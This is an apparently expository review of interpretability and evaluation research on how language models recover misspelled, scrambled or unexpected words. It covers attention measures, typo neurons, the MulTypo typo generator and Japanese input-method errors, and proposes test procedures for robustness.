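Ruscio and colleagues suggest that their findings can help assess the robustness of language models, but they did not test the five encoders on a downstream task, such as answering questions or classifying text. A fall in token attention leads to a misreading only if the vector at that position loses the meaning of the written word and the model relies on that vector for its answer, and the experiment measured neither of these.

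A fall in token attention isn't necessarily bad. It could help a model that has to recover "sugar" from "suger", and hurt one that has to notice "butter" in a sentence about a cup of tea. The 2023 experiment can't distinguish the two cases because no writer intended its replacement words, which therefore had no correct reading.

Changing the attention and observing the answer would give stronger evidence. Suppose an encoder trained to answer yes-or-no questions is given "She stirred a spoonful of butter into her tea" and answers yes when asked whether she sweetened it. A researcher could raise the token attention of "butter" in the last layers from 0.043 to 0.124 and multiply all the other weights at that position by about 0.92 to keep the total at 1. If this corrected the answer in many such sentences, low token attention would be a cause of the errors. If the answers stayed the same, it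 would probably be a by-product. It would be just as useful to lower the token attention of "butter" in a sentence about toast, where the model answers correctly, and see whether errors appear.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the rest of the network learned to work with the original weights and changing them might damage it. The researcher should therefore make equally large changes at other words in the same sentences for comparison. Zhai avoided the problem by training separate models with and without the own-word component, but did not test them on unexpected words.

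### Evidence from decoders

No direct replication on a decoder appears to exist as of October 2026, although there is work on how decoders attend to scrambled words. The closest study of ordinary words in unexpected places is *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten decoders short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. "Apple" is out of place because she hasn't eaten one before. All ten models still gave "apple" a higher probability than they did when the story had mentioned only pears.

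Takmaz and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible in a Dutch version of GPT-2, an early decoder from OpenAI. They measured how widely each head spread its attention at the word "again", excluding the word's attention to itself, and picked the 25 heads whose spread differed most between the two stories. They set the value vectors in those heads to zero, so the heads still computed attention weights but passed nothing on. This changed the probability of "apple" in the stories that had mentioned an apple but barely changed it in the one that had not.

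The 2023 experiment lacks this kind of intervention, which shows that those heads affect how unexpected a word is. Takmaz and colleagues believe that the heads track what "again" refers back to. A simpler possibility is that they make any word from earlier in the text more likely, since the one story that did not change was also the only one whose last word had not appeared earlier. In either case, the heads affected the prediction before the model reached "apple". The study shows how context creates an expectation, but not what a decoder does with a word that violates it.

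Repeating the 2023 experiment with a decoder would avoid one problem with the original, because a decoder assigns a probability to a word before reading it, so likelihood can't depend on copying the word from its own position. The researcher would need to compare the same position in the clean and changed sentences, because token attention in a decoder depends heavily on how many tokens come before. If token attention also fell in decoders, which train without random replacements, BERT's training task could not be the whole explanation.

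## Measuring whether a damaged word is recovered from its letters or from its context

A model that gives the right answer despite a typo may have recognised the damaged word from its remaining letters or inferred it from the rest of the text. The difference matters because a model that depends mainly on context is more likely to misread an unusual word.

Two 2025 studies of decoders differ on how much context helps. Tsuji and colleagues concluded that models repair typos using distant context as well as nearby tokens. Wei, Gao and colleagues concluded in *Word Form Matters* that models rely on the letters and that context makes very little difference.

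### How a model assembles a word from pieces

A typo usually splits a word into several tokens, which the model has to combine. Kaplan and colleagues tested where Llama 2 distinguishes a word from a meaningless string. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens while keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They then used a simple classifier that compared each string with its four nearest neighbours. It distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the layer 13 vector at the last token, but with only 61% accuracy using the vector one token earlier. Guessing would give 50%.

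In the first two or three layers, the second token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first. This attention then falls by up to 90%, and the feed-forward networks supply a representation of the whole word. To test whether this step matters, Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked Llama 2 for each country's capital. Its accuracy was 88%. Cancelling the feed-forward outputs that matched the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers, reduced accuracy to 41%. Cancelling the same number of random outputs reduced it to 74%.

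Busigin and Pinter examined the attention step by activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another. They paired splits that share their last piece, such as "po" plus "or", which Llama 2 assembles well, and "err" plus "or", which it assembles badly. Copying a single second-layer attention output from the good run into the bad one moved the result 53% of the way towards the good run's word. A comparable swap in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect. This attention step therefore seems to have a much larger effect when the pieces belong to one word than when they are separate words.

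Kaplan and colleagues normally gave the model the 100 tokens before each word. Without that context, the model recovered slightly fewer words, but the pattern was the same. This was early evidence that models assemble words mainly from their pieces. Even when a match in any layer counted as a success, the model still recovered fewer misspelled words (66%) than artificially split ones (93.2%).

Once a model has combined tokens into a word, the individual tokens may become harder to detect. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* reports that the vectors for multi-token words and names such as "Neil Young" lose information about their individual tokens in later layers. Late layers are therefore a poor place to look for evidence that the model used the letters.

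### Guessing a word from a misspelled definition

Tsuji and colleagues gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They started with 62,643 WordNet definitions and kept, for each model, the 5,000 to whose answers it assigned the highest probability (1,000 for the Llama models), so accuracy on clean input was 100% by design. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the token that mattered most for the answer. Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model still answered 86% correctly, and the 27-billion-parameter version answered 95% correctly.

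For every item, Tsuji and colleagues split the correctly spelled text into as many tokens as the typo produced. For example, "y" and "oung" were the control for "you" and "neg". If a model reacts to the typo but not to the control, the extra token can't be the reason.

They used this control to search for typo neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a feed-forward network computes between its two steps. For each neuron $n$, they averaged its activation over the damaged word and the position just before the answer, then calculated

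$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

If a neuron's average activation is 0.9 on typos, 0.2 on clean text and 0.7 on the split control (invented numbers), its score is 0.2, because most of its extra activation on typos comes from the splitting. Tsuji and colleagues used 100 items to find the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores, which they labelled typo neurons. They then set these neurons' outputs to zero and tested the model on the other 4,900 items.

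In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the typo neurons cut accuracy from 0.86 to 0.73 on misspelled definitions and from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean ones, so these neurons matter for ordinary text too. For a fairer comparison, the table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy each model lost without its typo neurons than without randomly chosen ones.

| Model | Extra loss on clean definitions | Extra loss on misspelled definitions |
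|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 6 | 11 |

Only three Qwen models lost clearly more on typos than on clean text. In the other seven, the typo neurons seem to do general work needed for any definition. Tsuji and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and acknowledge that their score can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs.

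Tsuji and colleagues' evidence that distant context helps is indirect. Gemma had many typo neurons in its early layers, Llama and Qwen had many in their late layers, and all the models had many in their middle layers. Earlier research associates the middle layers with wider context and the early and late layers with nearby tokens, so the researchers infer that typo neurons in the middle layers use the wider context. In Gemma, typo neurons in the layers 20% to 40% of the way up were also more common for items the model still answered correctly despite the typo. But the experiments never removed or changed any context, so they can't show how much the models needed it.

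### Do typo heads attend more widely?

The second piece of evidence concerns attention heads. For each head, Tsuji and colleagues measured how far its attention weights $P$ over the $m$ visible tokens departed from an even spread $U_m$:

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U_m)}{\log_2 m}$$

The numerator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The result is 0 if the head attends equally to every token and 1 if it attends to a single token. A head that divides its attention equally between two of eight tokens gets about 0.67. As with neurons, they then subtracted the larger of the clean and split scores from the typo score. The most negative results were about ten times as large in magnitude as the highest positive ones. From this, they concluded that typo heads repair words by attending widely.

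The formula favours that conclusion. A head scores positive only if its attention is more concentrated on typos than on both other versions, but it scores negative if its attention is less concentrated on typos than on at least one of them. A head with 0.50 on typos, 0.50 on clean text and 0.60 on the split control scores −0.10, even though it is no less concentrated on typos than on clean text. A fair test for wider attention would subtract the smaller of the clean-text and split-control values.

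Removing the typo heads gave mixed results. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the top 1.5% (three heads) cut accuracy on typos from 0.86 to 0.75, while removing three random heads cut it to 0.80. In the 27-billion-parameter version, accuracy was 0.67 after removing 22 typo heads but only 0.33 after removing 22 random ones. In the Llama models and the two largest Qwen models, removing either set reduced accuracy to below 0.2, even on clean text. A random set can easily include a head that the model needs for every answer, and Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Showing how important typo heads are would require comparing them with many random sets.

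### Scrambled words with and without context

Wei and colleagues varied the context directly. They built 7,556 samples from passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each sample had a target word of at least ten letters that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. They scrambled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the letters between the first and the last. At 50%, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also kept 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the other words and replaced the rest with underscores. They ran all 25 combinations through Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

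To measure recovery, they compared the vector $x_s$ at the last piece of the scrambled word with the vector $x_o$ of the intact word in the same layer. Their semantic reconstruction score is the cosine similarity of the two:

$$\text{SemRecScore} = \frac{x_o \cdot x_s}{\lVert x_o \rVert \, \lVert x_s \rVert}$$

In the first layer, the scrambled word's vector was unrelated to the original word's vector. By the last layer, words with 25% of their inner letters scrambled had recovered almost completely, while fully scrambled words reached only about 0.5. Context made little difference. With 25% scrambling, the curves for different amounts of context nearly overlapped, apart from a slight drop when no context remained. Even fully scrambled words gained almost nothing from context, which is surprising because they are the hardest to recover from their letters alone.

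The 70-billion-parameter model behaved differently in its later layers, where the scores of heavily scrambled words fell again. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models reinterpret such strings as unrelated words. Late layers also help predict the next token, so the scores could instead fall because the model has shifted from representing the current word to predicting what follows.

A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Even unrelated words can have similar vectors, as Li, Liu and Gao found with "the" in BERT, so a tester should also measure the similarity for an unrelated word in the same model, layer and sentence. If this baseline is 0.1, a score of 0.5 shows substantial recovery, but if the baseline is also 0.5, the model may have recovered nothing.

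Wei and colleagues tested the score by comparing versions of the same word scrambled to different degrees. When the score fell, the model's predicted continuation usually moved further from the one it gave for the intact word. This is weak support, because more scrambling worsens both, and a simple count of displaced letters would probably pass the same test. Busigin and Pinter provide better evidence for a similar score by comparing it across thousands of correctly spelled but artificially split words. The model's top prediction for the next token matched that for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of words with the highest similarity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

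Wei and colleagues also report that models attend more to a word's own letters as scrambling increases, which seems to conflict with the fall in token attention in the 2023 experiment. But their measure adds up the attention from the last piece to every piece of the word, so it tends to grow with the number of pieces. If a head attends equally to 20 tokens, one of which is an intact word, that word receives 1/20, or 5%, of the attention. If scrambling splits the word into four pieces, the text has 23 tokens and the word receives 4/23, or 17%, although the head still attends equally to every token. The equal-token-count control would show how much of the reported increase comes from this effect.

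### Why the two studies disagree

The studies measured different outcomes. Tsuji and colleagues scored the model's answer to a question, given after it had read the whole definition. Wei and colleagues examined a single vector at the end of the damaged word. In a decoder, that position cannot access later text, so restoring the second half of a sentence could not improve the score even if the model used it afterwards. When the damaged word was near the start of a passage, even "full context" provided only a few useful words.

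*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) suggests that later positions matter. Garg and Beck damaged a prompt, replaced the vector at one position with the vector from the clean prompt, and measured how much the correct answer's score changed. In a small transformer trained on number sequences, restoring a damaged position in the first layer had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged positions had more effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect came from restoring the final position, where the model produces its answer. Language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift.

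This pattern could arise if the model repairs a word after reading what follows. However, the shift alone doesn't prove that the model used context to repair the word, because information about any word, damaged or not, has to reach the final position before it can affect the answer. Because of the shift, a measurement at the damaged word can miss part of the process.

The choice of words also meant that context could add little information. Scrambling keeps all of a word's letters, and this study also kept the first and last in place. If "relationship" is the only word that fits "relatinioshp", the noisy-channel rule gives it a probability close to 1, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Context would have more influence on a typo that could be several different words.

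An unscrambled word gets a reconstruction score close to 1 even with all its context removed, so Wei and colleagues appear to have placed the intact word in the same masked text as the scrambled one. If so, the score measures how much scrambling changes the word's vector within a given context, but not what the context contributes to both the intact and scrambled words' vectors. A model could represent the word quite differently with and without its sentence and still get the same score in both conditions.

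### Scrambled letters that fit two words

Whether a word can be identified from its scrambled letters depends on how many other words share those letters. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted these collisions in the British National Corpus by putting the inner letters of every word in alphabetical order, so that "form" and "from" became the same string, as did "except" and "expect". Only 1,372 of 1,094,782 distinct words, about 0.12%, collided with another. This supports the suspicion that nearly all the long words in the study by Wei and colleagues could be identified from their letters.

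Ambiguous words make up a much larger share of text than of the vocabulary, because they include common words such as "from" and "could". The 1,372 ambiguous words occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. Ignoring these collisions would therefore be a mistake in a system that handles everyday text, even though they involve only a small part of the vocabulary.

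Sperduti and Moreo then replaced each ambiguous word with a blank and checked which of the colliding words BERT considered more likely. It preferred the right one in 96.58% of 2.55 million sentences. Accuracy was 99.7% for "from" and "form", but only 39.1% for "spectre" and "sceptre", and 47.5% for "enquire" and the name "Enrique". Because the sentences contain so many common words, the overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on rare ones. Always choosing the more common word would also work well on many pairs, so that should be the baseline.

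These results show that context can separate the candidates when the letters cannot. They don't show that a model uses context this way when it reads scrambled text, because BERT's input was an otherwise clean sentence with a blank. BERT could also use the words on both sides of the blank, while a decoder reads from left to right. The words "I filled in the" already favor "form", but if only "The" comes before the damaged word, the decoder needs the words that follow.

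In another experiment, Sperduti and Moreo trained small versions of BERT from scratch, one on normal Wikipedia text and one on text with the inner letters of each word sorted. After equal training, the first model averaged 0.712 on a set of language tasks and the second averaged 0.675. With four times as much training, the second model reached 0.709. So the order of the inner letters carries little information that these tasks need, although the second model did worse at judging grammar. However, each word always had the same sorted spelling, so the model could learn that spelling as if it were a new word and didn't have to repair it.

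### Evidence that letters alone can be enough

Other work has interfered with the recovery of words from letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models correctly spelled questions split into single-character tokens. In each layer, they compared the vector at every character with the model's input embeddings and listed the five best matches. Their recovery score is the share of the question's original tokens that appear somewhere in those lists.

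At their best layers, the models recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens, depending on the model and the dataset. To test whether the models used the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed the component pointing towards each word from the vectors of its characters. Accuracy fell substantially when they began doing this in the early layers but hardly changed when they began in the late ones. Blocking attention between a word's characters in the early layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy. Together, these interventions are stronger evidence than the reconstruction score that models build words from their letters and then use those words.

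The recovery score is less useful for comparing models. On a set of school science questions, character-by-character input lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 2.3 for Qwen 2.5 7B, although Gemma recovered 97% of the tokens and Qwen only 54%. Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70%, but its accuracy fell by 35.8 points. Qwen may represent words in a form that comparison with its input embeddings doesn't reveal.

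Busigin and Pinter found further evidence that the early layers depend mainly on the pieces. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's vectors as input, to predict from the third layer of Llama 2 whether the model would assemble a split word successfully. On words without context, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, compared with 50% for guessing. On different words in Wikipedia sentences, the AUROC was still 0.91. They left out the middle 60% of words, whose outcomes were less clear, so the task was easier than it would be in practice. The same probe became much less accurate in deeper layers, as context accumulated at the last piece.

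Garg and Beck provide a rough comparison of how much letters and context contribute to the answer. Accuracy fell less when they shuffled the inner letters of words in a prompt than when they deleted words and left only the remaining context. This suggests that the models used the damaged letters, though deleting many words also removes context that would help with the others.

### Dividing a vector between word and context

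None of these experiments measures how much of a vector comes from the word and how much from its surroundings. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, did this for correctly spelled words that can belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged the vectors for each word $i$ in each class $c$ and split the average into four parts:

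$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

$\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is what the word adds in either class, $\beta$ is what the class adds, and $\gamma$ is specific to that word in that class. Suppose one number in the vector averages 6 for "walk" as a noun, 2 for "walk" as a verb, 3 for "talk" as a noun and 1 for "talk" as a verb. The overall average is 3, "walk" adds 1 and being a noun adds 1.5. These sum to 5.5 for "walk" as a noun, so $\gamma$ is the remaining 0.5.

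An average over a few sentences still contains some accidental effects of those sentences. Houghton and colleagues therefore split each word's occurrences in half, calculated every part separately in each half, and counted only what the halves had in common. In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the word itself accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation between vectors, its class for 1% to 3%, and the combination for 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% was specific to the context.

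A word's vector can still identify the word when much of the vector comes from context. For example, the vector for "walk" in a sentence about a dog can contain information about the dog as well as the word itself. These figures come from small models and undamaged words, but a tester could apply the same method to typos by replacing the two grammatical classes with two conditions, intact and damaged. If the part of the vector that belongs to the word remained the same in both, the model would have recovered the word in a form that doesn't depend on a particular sentence.

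### A procedure for a tester with access to the model

In nearly all these experiments, the intended word suited its sentence, so the letters and the context favored the same answer. To separate their effects, a tester needs some items in which only one is informative and others in which they conflict. The letters in "setcpre" fit both "sceptre" and "spectre", while those in "relatinioshp" fit only "relationship".

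| Item | Words that fit the letters | Word that fits the context | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The king raised his setcpre" | sceptre, spectre | sceptre | use of earlier context |
| "The setcpre lay beside the crown" | sceptre, spectre | sceptre | use of later context |
| "The couple ended their relatinioshp" | relationship | relationship | recovery when both agree |
| "The king raised his relatinioshp" | relationship | sceptre | whether context overrules the letters |

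The last kind of item matters most for robustness. If a model reads "relatinioshp" as "sceptre", context has overruled letters that clearly identify another word. With the items ready, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Run each item with the word intact, damaged, and correctly spelled but cut into as many tokens as the damaged version. Ask a question whose answer differs between the candidate words.
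2. In every layer, compare the vector at the last piece of the damaged word with the vectors of both candidates in the same sentence, and with that of an unrelated word as a baseline. In the second item, examine later positions too, because the decoder reaches "crown" only after the damaged word.
3. Prevent the pieces of the word from attending to one another in the early layers, as Yang and colleagues did. In a separate run, prevent the pieces and all later positions from attending to the informative context, such as "king" or "crown".
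4. Copy the vector at the last piece from a run with "spectre" into a run with "sceptre", and check whether the answer changes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with randomly chosen attention links and positions, using many random sets, and run the same interventions on clean text.

If blocking the pieces changes the answer to the third item but blocking the context doesn't, the model was working from the letters. If blocking "king" changes the answer to the first item, the model was using the context to choose between the candidates. An intervention is weak evidence about repair specifically if it does equal damage to clean items, as switching off the typo neurons did in most of the models Tsuji and colleagues tested. Step 4 shows whether the answer depends on the vector measured in step 2. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have taken the word's meaning from other positions or from earlier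 layers.

The tester should also include clean questions that the model already gets wrong. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such questions to test whether a typo puts a model into a distinct internal state or into the state that accompanies any wrong answer. Without these questions, a probe that appears to detect failed repairs might only detect difficult questions.

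A probe that passes this check could also help after the test. Garg and Beck trained probes on first-layer vectors to predict which damaged prompts would lead to a wrong answer, with an average AUROC of 0.78. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught about 26% of failures, 2.6 times as many as flagging 10% at random. The other three quarters would go unflagged, so a low risk score does not guarantee that the model has recovered the word correctly.

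## Testing with typing errors and everyday messages

Most people who test a model can see only its answers, not its vectors or attention weights. They can still run a paired test by giving the model each item twice, once clean and once with typos, and comparing the answers. The test also needs items in which the writer meant an unusual word, because a model that always chose the expected word would do very well on typos.

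### Collected and generated typos

Sperduti and Moreo classify the misspellings in test data by origin. Natural misspellings come from text that a person wrote, and synthetic ones come from a program. Hybrid ones are real misspellings that a program takes from a list and inserts into clean sentences.

Natural typos are realistic, but the text usually has no clean version, so someone has to write one by guessing what the writer meant. Wikipedia's edit history supplies both versions, but its typos are those that stayed in an article until an editor noticed them, and people may make different ones in a hurried message. With generated typos, the tester knows the intended word and can vary the number and type of errors while keeping everything else the same. However, the program that generates them may make errors no person would make.

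### Which words to spare and how many to change

Testers should leave numbers and names unchanged unless the rest of the item shows what the original was. If "Tom buys 15 apples" becomes "Tom buys 16 apples", nothing in the text indicates a typo, and a model that calculates with 16 has read the sentence correctly. Names can cause the same problem, because a typo can turn "Maria" into "Marie" or make one drug's name look more like another's.

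A test that adds typing errors only to words is easier than real use, because people mistype numbers too. Testers could include mistyped numbers in a separate set of items and give credit for a question such as "Did you mean 15 or 50?"

The tester also has to decide which parts of the prompt to add typos to. With typos in the answer options of a multiple-choice question, a model may work out the right answer but fail to match it to a letter. With typos in the instructions, it may answer in the wrong format. Neither failure shows that the model misread the question.

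The number of typing errors in a test should match what is typical for that kind of text. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024), which tested medical language models, cites an estimate that up to 7% of words in patient notes are misspelled. It added one to four typos to each medical exam question, which is 1% to 4% of the words in a 100-word question. Rates of 10% to 15% are plausible for web searches, but hardly anyone misspells half their words. Testing at higher rates can show where a model breaks down, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use.

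Low typo rates are hard to apply to short items. At 2%, a 20-word question should receive 0.4 typos, which rounds to none. If the program adds at least one typo to every item, the actual rate for that question is 5%. It is better to set the rate for the whole collection and leave items that receive no typos out of the comparison.

### How MulTypo makes a typo

MulTypo, a program from Zhao, Liu and colleagues' *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), generates human-like typos in 12 languages. The example sentence "She stirred two spoonfuls of butter into her tea" has nine words.

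1. **Number of typos.** MulTypo multiplies the number of words by the chosen error rate and rounds the result. The sentence receives one typo at a rate of 10%, four at 40% and six at 70%.

2. **Word.** Longer words attract more typos, so the chance of choosing a word $w$ is proportional to the square root of its length:

$$P(w) = \frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{v}\sqrt{|v|}}$$

MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, including those written as words, so "two" cannot be chosen. Of the other eight words, "spoonfuls" has an 18% chance of being chosen, "butter" 15% and "of" 8%. "Spoonfuls" is only about twice as likely to be chosen as "of", although it is four and a half times as long.

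3. **Position.** Typists rarely get the first letter wrong, so it has a weight of 0 and never changes. The second letter has a weight of 0.1 and the last 0.2, with those between them spaced evenly. In "butter", this gives the "u" a 13% chance, the two "t"s 17% and 20%, the "e" 23% and the "r" 27%.

4. **Type of error.** Suppose that MulTypo has picked the "e". On an English keyboard, its neighbours in the same row are "w" and "r".

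| Error | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the letter with a neighbour | 28.25% | "buttwr" or "buttrr" |
| Delete the letter | 28.25% | "buttr" |
| Swap two adjacent letters | 28.25% | not allowed here |
| Insert a neighbour after the letter | 15.25% | "buttewr" or "butterr" |

MulTypo is less likely to insert letters because a 2012 study of keystroke logs by Baba and Suzuki found insertions less common. It swaps letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, since such swaps happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. In "butter", the left hand types both "e" and "r", so MulTypo would try another type of error instead of swapping them. It could swap the "u" and the first "t", giving "btuter".

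5. **Check and repeat.** MulTypo rejects edits that cancel each other out, such as changing a letter and then changing it back. It then halves the word's weight, which reduces the chance of picking "butter" again from 15% to 8%, and continues until it has made enough typos.

None of the checks that Zhao and colleagues describe uses a dictionary, so MulTypo could turn "a pot of tea" into "a pit of tea" by replacing the "o" with the "i" next to it on the keyboard. "Pit" is spelled correctly, so the model can only detect the error from context. A tester should look up every generated typo in a dictionary and score those that are real words separately.

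The rule for numbers can also protect too many words, because it excludes any word that contains an item on the list. If the English list includes "one" and "ten", MulTypo will never misspell "money" or "often".

### Checking that the typos look human

To test whether MulTypo's errors look natural, Zhao and colleagues compared them with those of a simpler program that made the same four types of error without taking the keyboard layout into account. At least 15 people per language each read 30 sentences, half from each program, and judged whether the typos looked natural. In English, they judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the other program's. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages. The exception was Arabic, where the averages were 6.0 for MulTypo and 6.6 for the other program.

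The instructions to participants probably helped MulTypo. They described natural typos as mistakes people might realistically make on a physical keyboard, and their example, errors influenced by the layout or by adjacent keys, is what distinguishes MulTypo from the cruder program. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the sentences, but it received the same instructions.

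The comparison also lacked real typos, so a score of 10 out of 15 is hard to interpret. Two thirds of the sentences had error rates of 40% or 70%, and participants might have rejected many of them even if a person had typed every error. A tester could mix in sentences with real typos at the same rates and leave the keyboard out of the instructions. If people accepted the generated and real ones about equally often, that would be much stronger evidence that the generated typos are realistic.

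MulTypo simulates only physical keyboards. On a phone, people hit different wrong keys, and autocorrect can replace a typo with a real but unintended word. Results from MulTypo may therefore not apply to messages typed on phones.

### Results for 18 open models

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 families. Half had been further trained to follow instructions, a step called instruction tuning. The tests covered inference between sentences, reading comprehension, general knowledge, school mathematics and translation, although not every language had every test. Typos also appeared in the three worked examples given with each question.

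Every model family lost accuracy as the error rate rose. At a 10% error rate, the instruction-tuned Qwen models fell from over 50 to around 45 on reading comprehension but barely changed on inference, which meant deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On mathematics, their score fell from about 40 on clean input to about 27 at a 70% error rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification.

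Guessing complicates that comparison because random answers would score about 33 on the inference test, which has three possible answers, but would almost never be right on the mathematics problems. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B in four languages, the inference score fell from 55.8 at a 10% error rate to 43.2 at 70%, losing more than half of its lead over guessing. Its mathematics score fell from 53.8 to 38.8 over the same range, a drop of 28%. Relative to guessing, inference was the more fragile task for that model.

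Zhao and colleagues cut answers off after 200 tokens, which may also have affected the mathematics results. A model that uses some of those tokens to work out a damaged word could reach the limit before it gives a result. A tester should allow longer answers, or count unfinished ones separately from wrong ones.

Larger Gemma models lost a smaller share of their accuracy, but not fewer points. The table shows the losses of the instruction-tuned models at a 10% error rate, averaged over tasks and languages. The losses in points are calculated from the published scores and percentages.

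| Model | Share of clean score lost | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.7% | 2.9 |

Gemma's percentage losses shrink with size because its clean scores rise, from about 24 to about 61. Typos make the largest model lose about as many correct answers per hundred questions as the smallest. The largest is still preferable because it answers far more questions with typos correctly. In the Qwen family, neither the percentage loss nor the number of correct answers lost falls steadily with size.

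Two simple remedies did not make the models more robust to typing errors. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean input, but the tuned Gemma models' mathematics scores still fell from about 48 to 33 at an error rate of 40%. Giving the models more worked examples raised some scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and damaged questions.

The effect of typos varied more between languages than between model sizes. At a 10% typo rate, Gemma's average score fell by 11.9% in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and 1.5% in German, but rose by 2% in English. Since typos are unlikely to help, the rise gives a rough idea of how much these averages vary by chance. The losses in Russian and Bengali are much larger than that, so a good result in English doesn't show that a model can handle typos in other languages.

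### Why crude typos give a different picture

When typos ignore the keyboard, models tend to look less robust. Zhao and colleagues compared three sources of typos using Gemma 3 4B in English, German, French and Hindi. One source was WikiTypos, a collection of real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history. The results for mathematics were:

| Source of typos | 10% of words | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
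| Cruder program | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| WikiTypos | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

The noisy-channel rule may partly explain the low scores in the first row. Someone who hits a neighbouring key instead of the "e" in "butter" can produce only "buttwr" or "buttrr", while a random replacement could be any of 25 letters. Each neighbouring-key typo is therefore more common than each random one, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to have learned from similar typos in its training text. MulTypo also never changes the first letter. If the cruder program changes it as often as any other letter, the program sometimes removes a clue that MulTypo always keeps.

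In a second comparison, with Qwen 3 4B, typos from the cruder generator hurt performance significantly more at every rate in reading comprehension and mathematics. The difference was not significant at any rate for inference or general knowledge.

The WikiTypos results raise doubts about MulTypo's realism. Zhao and colleagues say that the damage from MulTypo generally lies between that of the other two sources, but in mathematics MulTypo did the least damage at every error rate. At 70%, the effect of the Wikipedia errors was much closer to that of the crude errors than to MulTypo's. Some of the Wikipedia errors aren't typos, because editors also replace words with others of different meaning, which can alter a mathematics problem. MulTypo also leaves all numbers intact. If the other two sources changed number words, they made some problems impossible to solve, which would explain part of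 the gap. Repeating the comparison with the same words left intact in all three sources and no changes of meaning would show how much of the gap comes from the typing errors themselves.

### Input methods and speech recognition

Japanese writers usually type a word's pronunciation in Roman letters and let a program called an input method editor convert it into Japanese characters. If they choose the wrong conversion, they get a correctly written but wrong word, since "sanka", for example, can become either "participation" or "oxidation". If they make a typing mistake, it can affect more than one letter, because the program converts whatever they typed. For example, "sanak" comes out as a meaningless mixture of characters.

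Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. They changed the questions but not the answer options. Average accuracy on clean input was 60.9%.

| Error | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Wrong letter typed, then converted | −6.7 |
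| Two letters swapped, then converted | −4.7 |
| Wrong word with the same pronunciation | −0.4 |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | about 0 |
| Letters and digits in their wide Japanese form | +0.1 |

In one question about which current game console had an eight-button controller, the word for "currently" became a homophone meaning "original sin". Models could still answer correctly. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the surrounding text often supplied enough information, but a correct answer doesn't show that the models recovered the intended word. They may have ignored the wrong word, since the question has the same answer without it.

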